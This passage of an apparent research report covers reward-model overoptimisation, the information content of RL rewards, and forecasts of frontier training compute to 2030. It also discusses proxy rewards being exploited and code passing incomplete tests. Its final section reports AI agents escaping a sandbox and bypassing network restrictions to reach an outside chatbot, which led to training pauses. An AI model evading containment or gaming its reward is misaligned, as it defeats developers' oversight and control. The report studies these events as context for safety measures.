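Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods, because the methods use it so differently. It works better for comparing runs of the same method.

Larger proxy reward models were harder to over-optimise. For both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size, while α in RL hardly changed. A smaller β gives a later and higher peak in true reward. More training data for the proxy also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons it performed little better than chance. The size of the model being optimised had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL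 divergence during RL acted like stopping the run early and gave no better true reward at a given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will reward length without limit, even after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If half of the variation in its scores is noise, about half of the apparent gain is real, so the true reward still rises.

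Fresh training data should therefore delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times over the same total distance would add β × d × ln k to the true reward, or 1.4 × β × d for four rounds. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that distances add up from one round to the next, and did not test this.

### Later tests of these curves

The RL curve also describes methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the RL curve, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

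In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

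They derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit on the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. Only more data can, and its effect is slow. With p set to 1 for simplicity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the limit by only 37%.

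With error-free comparisons, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the best true reward. The fit was slightly worse with realistic noise in the comparisons, and for the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted equally well. A curve proportional to M fitted far worse in every case. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, so their results don't show whether the same law holds when RL changes a model's weights.

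These experiments also provide little evidence about rewards that a program can check, which developers now use for much of their RL. A correct answer to a maths problem is what the developer wants, so there is no gap between the proxy and the true reward. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, scores on maths problems levelled off as RL continued, whereas with a reward model they would eventually have declined. Other automatic checks are less complete. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, so incomplete tests could cause the same problems as a reward model's errors.

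### How much information a reward contains

Another way to measure training is to calculate how much a model could learn from its training signal, as Ord does in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

In pretraining, the amount of information in a token depends on how well the model can predict it. A token contains about 16 bits for a model that knows nothing and 11 bits for one that knows only how common each token is. For most of training, it contains about 3 bits, because context makes the text quite predictable. The Chinchilla formula gives a similar figure, predicting a loss of 2.00 nats per token for GPT-3, or 2.9 bits.

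In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns one thing at the end of each attempt, which is whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability q, the average information is

H = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

The average information from a pass-or-fail attempt reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. A success at 1% provides 6.6 bits because it is rare, but 99 of every 100 attempts fail and teach the model very little.

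| Training signal | Tokens per signal | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, after the early stages | 1 | about 3 |
| RL on long reasoning problems | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 |
| RL on long tasks with tools | about 1,000,000 | under 0.000001 |

Ord guessed the figure of a million tokens, based on tasks for which testers allowed o3 up to 16 million tokens. Ord estimates that information per hour of training has fallen overall by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

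The AI company Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this argument in *LoRA Without Regret*. If RL provides so little information, a model should need to change very few numbers to absorb it. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For each table of weights W, it learns two much smaller tables, B and A, and uses W + γBA in place of W, where γ is a constant. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the add-on for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model.

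The researchers trained this model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which should provide at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 add-on reached the same peak score as full training, which supports the idea that RL needs little capacity. But the result is a weak test of the bit count, because at 16 bits per parameter the add-on could store 48 million bits, 150 times the supposed maximum.

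By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero got very little information from RL. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which makes 5.3 million attempts in total. At one bit per attempt, that is as much information as 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text, or just over half of one of GPT-3's 94,000 batches. Yet the RL used 6% to 23% as much compute as GPT-3's entire training.

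RL improved reasoning models a great deal, so a bit of information from reward must improve a model far more than a bit from ordinary text. Ord accepts much of this argument. He points out that his figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, that partial credit could raise those limits for RL, and that much of the internet is of little value to a model's users. He suspects that the small amount of information RL provides limits how broadly a model improves more than how deeply.

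RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. Beren Millidge offers an explanation, which he labels speculative, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He accepts that RL provides few bits of information, but argues that they all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern details that make no difference to it. On this view, RL works well when a capable base model is already close to the desired behaviour, but it couldn't teach a model language from scratch because that takes far too many bits.

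The bit count also doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour changes. A single bit could be enough to indicate that writing out reasoning works better, and training the model to do this would change almost every answer it gives.

### How far RL moves a model

Measurements of KL divergence suggest that RL changes a model less than the main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty on KL divergence.

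Supervised fine-tuning and RL could both reach high scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened older skills, which RL left nearly intact. KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 71% of the variation in the language experiments and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it as KL(before ‖ after), so their values aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

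RL stays closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does because it learns from the model's own attempts. It can only reinforce answers the model already gives some of the time, whereas the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may come from any source. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, of all the models that always succeed, RL reaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than RL if the examples are right, as it did in the image experiment when the labels were chosen to minimise KL divergence.

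One result from the science questions counts against part of Millidge's argument. He says that RL clearly outperforms fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, even though fine-tuning provides information on every token. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method equivalent to this fine-tuning, drawing new answers from the model as it changed, and it performed much like ordinary RL. Millidge may mean versions that collect many answers before each round of training, so that the answers become outdated as the model changes.

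Changes in the weights are a poor substitute for KL divergence. In the image experiment, the size of the weight change explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how the researchers measured that size. Counting the changed weights would have been even more misleading. Other researchers had reported that RL alters only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this effect in their own runs to the 16-bit number format, which rounded many small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the effect disappeared and performance stayed the same.

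### What happens as an RL run gets longer

Test scores give a lower limit on how far a longer RL run has moved a model. For the rise from about 26% to 88% on OpenAI's AIME chart for o3, which took 10,000 times more RL compute, the smallest possible KL divergence is

0.88 × ln(0.88/0.26) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.74) = 0.85 nats per problem

or 1.2 bits. A rise of that size needn't have moved the model even one nat. If all the problems were equally hard, a perfect grader that picked the best of seven attempts by the weaker model would also reach 88%.

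The true distance is probably much larger, because RL also changes how a model works. In a longer run by Thinking Machines, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote increasingly long reasoning and began to check its own work and backtrack. According to figures cited by Ord, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. RL may not explain the whole increase, because DeepSeek may also have changed other things between the two versions.

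Longer answers also make KL divergence harder to compare between models, because the total for an answer is the sum over its tokens. At the same average of 0.001 nats per token, the total is 12 nats for a 12,000-token answer and 23 nats for a 23,000-token answer.

There seems to be no public series of KL divergence or any similar measure for frontier models to compare with estimates of training compute. Outsiders can't calculate one for closed models because they would need the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same answers. Even developers who have these probabilities would have to choose a starting point, a set of prompts and an order for the two models, and keep them the same for every release.

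## How far training compute can grow by 2030

If the largest training runs keep growing 4x a year, a run in 2030 will use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 650,000 times GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that the supply of chips, power and data would allow this. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports that conclusion, but a developer would have to put a much larger share of its chips into one run than developers do now. Growth seems more likely to slow from about 2028.

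Forecasters can extend the trend in past models' training compute, or they can estimate the chips, power, data, time and money a developer could get and calculate the largest training run these would allow.

### Extending the trend

Extending the trend takes only a starting point C₀, a growth rate g and a number of years t:

C = C₀ × g^t

The table starts from the central estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, and runs for four years.

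| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | Run in September 2030 (FLOP) | OOM above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4x | More and faster chips, but no longer runs | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.9 |
| 3.5x | Average from GPT-3 to Astra | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5.6 |
| 4x | Epoch AI's 2024 study | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.8 |
| 5x | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.0 × 10²⁹ | 6.2 |

The highest result is 19 times the lowest, and an error in the estimate for Astra would shift every row by the same factor.

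A fitted line also doesn't show what sustains the growth. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the 11.5x a year that OpenAI reported in 2018 would have predicted a training run of 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP by September 2026, over 1,700 times the estimate for Astra.

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends in their supercomputer data in the same way. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the leading machine of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. That much power is almost twice the 2024 capacity of all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States. A projection this large is a reason to check whether anyone could supply the chips, money and power.

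### The four limits in Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, made this check for four possible limits.

| Limit | What a developer could get by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
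| Latency | Depends on network and batch size | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

A training run can only be as large as the tightest limit allows. After considering all four limits, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It judged that power was the most likely limit, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the whole run needed up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, training with 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. These changes would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly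 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 GW of power for AI by 2030. It assumed the leading company would control a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, which would give that run 8 GW. New gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but transmission lines take about ten, so money alone might not raise the total quickly.

The study predicted that advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the production of memory would limit the supply of chips. It projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

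The data limit follows from the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D/20 parameters into the formula 6 × P × D gives

C = 0.3 × D²

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text and that images and video could add about 400 trillion more. The range of estimates is very wide because nobody knows how much a language model gains from video or how many tokens a second of video is worth. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which might remove the data limit but could double the compute needed.

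Latency is the delay before each step of the calculation can start. A model processes a batch one layer at a time, and adding chips doesn't shorten the delays between layers. For example, a model with 1,000 layers and a minimum delay of 120 microseconds per layer needs at least 0.12 seconds per batch, so it can process at most 200 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP under the Chinchilla rule. Slower connections between servers would lower the limit, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is more than 3,000 times the estimate for Astra.

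### Chip supply since 2024

Chip production has kept up with the study's projection. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. The study's range for the number of chips, combined with its assumption that new chips get 44% faster each year, implies growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Some suppliers are growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

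The study's assumption about how developers divide their chips looks much less realistic. Epoch AI reasoned that if training compute grows fourfold each year, training the next model takes four times as much compute as running the current ones, or 80% of the total. But in later work on the power demands of frontier training, it found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference.

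Astra's run was smaller still relative to the available chips. Its 100,000 GPUs were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at that time, so Astra's run used 1.6% of them. The 2024 study assumed that a single run could use 26%.

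The next table shows how much this matters. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them in that year. Both rows assume that sales grow 2.5x in 2026. After that, one row assumes that sales keep growing at the same rate, and the other that spending stays flat and sales grow only with the 1.49x annual improvement in performance per dollar. Training runs last 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

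| Chip sales after 2026 | World total, end of 2029 | Run using 26% | Run using 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5x a year | 870 million | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Flat spending | 290 million | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The world would have enough chips for the training run that Epoch AI described even if spending stayed flat. But if developers keep dividing their chips as they do now, the largest run of 2030 would be much smaller, even with rapid growth in sales.

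Power may also be less of an obstacle than the 2024 study suggested. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it meets that forecast and uses most of its capacity for training, OpenAI alone could supply the study's 8 GW for the leading training run three years early. In a joint study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

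### What the largest data centres could deliver

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's count of individual sites. This is slower than the long-run growth in training compute.

The table shows how much compute some of the largest existing and planned sites could supply at 40% utilisation. These figures are upper limits, not forecasts, because reaching them would require a developer to use every chip on the site for one run, and no company has announced plans to do that. The last column is for a run of 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest worth doing.

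| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | 90 days (FLOP) | 8.6 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027, planned | 2.0 million | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028, planned | 3.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI's site list gives Colossus 2 only 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but that figure is for July 2026 and the data centre may have grown since.

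Known plans suggest that the largest sites will grow more slowly. The largest site would go from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. At the old pace, it would reach 6.5 million by then. Epoch AI may not know of every project, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a much larger site due by January 2028 would probably have to be under construction already.

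Hyperion alone would also be too small to keep training compute on trend. Growth of 4.2x a year from Grok 4 would require about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by April 2028, more than twice what Hyperion could supply in its first 90 days.

Developers can get past the limits of one site by training across several. Each site processes part of a batch, then the sites exchange gradients. The 2024 study calculated that each exchange for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds over a single high-end network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches in parallel, along with the faster switches expected by 2030, would raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between sites is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

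### Why runs beyond nine months don't pay

A developer that wants to release a model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3x more efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35x more performance per dollar. If both are fixed when training starts, the effective compute E of a run lasting T years is

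E ∝ T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because the developer had to start with older technology. The product is largest when

T = 1 / ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months. The 90% interval, which reflects uncertainty about both rates, is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improved 6x a year instead of 3x, the best length would be only 5.7 months.

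The peak is quite flat. According to the formula, a 90-day run achieves two-thirds of the maximum effective compute. Extending it to 8.6 months takes 2.9 times as much raw compute but yields only 1.5 times as much effective compute, because the developer has to start almost six months earlier. This could explain why OpenAI's runs don't seem to have grown much longer since GPT-4.

If training runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, they would reach the limit in about May 2027 (interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Raw compute would then grow only through the number of chips, at 1.69x a year, and their speed, at 1.41x. Together these give growth of 2.4x a year, down from about 4x. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or training across more sites. They can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting for those chips before starting.

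### Money and the remaining slack

Leading developers have been able to expand their compute faster than chip production because they use only part of the world's chips. OpenAI had 10–15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x for the world total.

The leading AI companies' compute can't grow faster than the world total indefinitely. In Josh You's illustration for Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

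With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year, spending would then have to grow 2.7x a year to keep up 4x growth. You suggests that AI investment might start at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that rate, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

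The best argument for continued growth is that developers have a lot of slack to use up first. Starting from Astra's run, a developer could in principle:

- put 80% of its chips into the run instead of 14%, a factor of 5.7;
- raise its share of the world's chips from 11% to 33%, a factor of 3;
- train for 8.6 months instead of 90 days, a factor of 2.9;
- use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, a factor of about 2.

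Together these would allow a run about 100 times larger, before counting any new chips. But each step can happen only once, and most have serious drawbacks. Chips used for the final run can't serve paying customers or test new methods, and three developers could each have a third of the world's chips only if no one else had any. OpenAI's decision to build GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 suggests that developers won't make these sacrifices when they can improve models more cheaply through better post-training.

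Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth will continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for why growth might depart from this trend are investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how AI is developed, such as automating much of the research.

Vladimir Nesov's projection lies between the two views. Nesov estimates that pretraining a leading model will take 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, or growth of 3.9x a year. He projects slower growth after that, with 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. The 2028 figure assumes that a developer with 10 GW of capacity at the end of 2027 uses 3 GW of it for three months, at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

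Nesov also expects developers to run short of data. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the 200 trillion different tokens that Nesov assumes are available. The developer could use each token about twice and make the model about twice as large as would otherwise be best. This would keep raw compute the same but make each operation less useful. The projection is one analyst's estimate, and the figures of 200 trillion tokens and 3 GW are guesses.

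The largest training run in 2030 seems most likely to use between 3 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching the lower figure requires only more and faster chips. Reaching the higher one also requires either that developers use much of their slack or that investment keeps growing very quickly.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that compute and algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which for compute means growth of 3.2x a year. Starting from GPT-4, this rate gives 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, compared with a central estimate of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra. That estimate implies growth of about 0.45 OOM a year between the two models, so the compute half of the forecast has been accurate so far. Both rates are below the fitted trend of 0.7 OOM a year.

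Nobody can judge the other half of his forecast, algorithmic progress, with much confidence. His rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year is within the range of estimates, but so are 0.3 and 1.0. His combined forecast of one OOM of effective compute a year is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the largest run to date and assumed growth of 4x a year. Growth at that rate from the study's publication in August 2024 gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and 9 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, was well above the July 2025 figure, and Astra almost exactly matches the September 2026 one. Astra's match is partly luck, because the largest run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was already eight months old when the study was published. Growth from that model's release gives 2.3 × 10²⁷ for September 2026, nearly three times the central estimate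 for Astra.

The study was more cautious about funding. It suggested that investors might be convinced if a model such as GPT-5 earned over $20 billion in its first year, and it cited reports of a $100 billion data centre planned for 2028 as a sign of ambition. By 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and the industry's annual investment was approaching $1 trillion.

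### Deliberate pauses

None of these projections included the possibility that developers would stop training for safety reasons. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on its newest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It also began to monitor more of its training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, according to 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The inference in RL is the model writing its attempts, which accounts for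 about a quarter of the operations, so monitoring would add roughly 5% to the compute for a run.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL training of its frontier models on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would not restart the affected run and might pause again.

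Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Outsiders can't verify any of this because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one.

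Pauses of this length barely affect the trend. At 4x a year, compute grows by 10% in the 25 days that OpenAI's two pauses lasted and by 17% in six weeks. Both figures are far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of a frontier run's compute. A delayed run needn't be smaller, because new chips keep arriving during the delay.

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would mainly slow the discovery of better algorithms, so it would affect effective compute more than raw compute.

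OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and in late November neither company had announced a general halt. But employees of both companies said that stopping the training of more advanced models was one option under discussion, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

An agreed limit on capability could restrict growth much more than a pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set a common ceiling until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that one proposed measure is how well a model predicts text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Under a ceiling based on this loss, developers with better algorithms would reach the limit with less raw compute.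 The ceiling would not restrict improvements from RL that leave the pretraining loss unchanged, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures.
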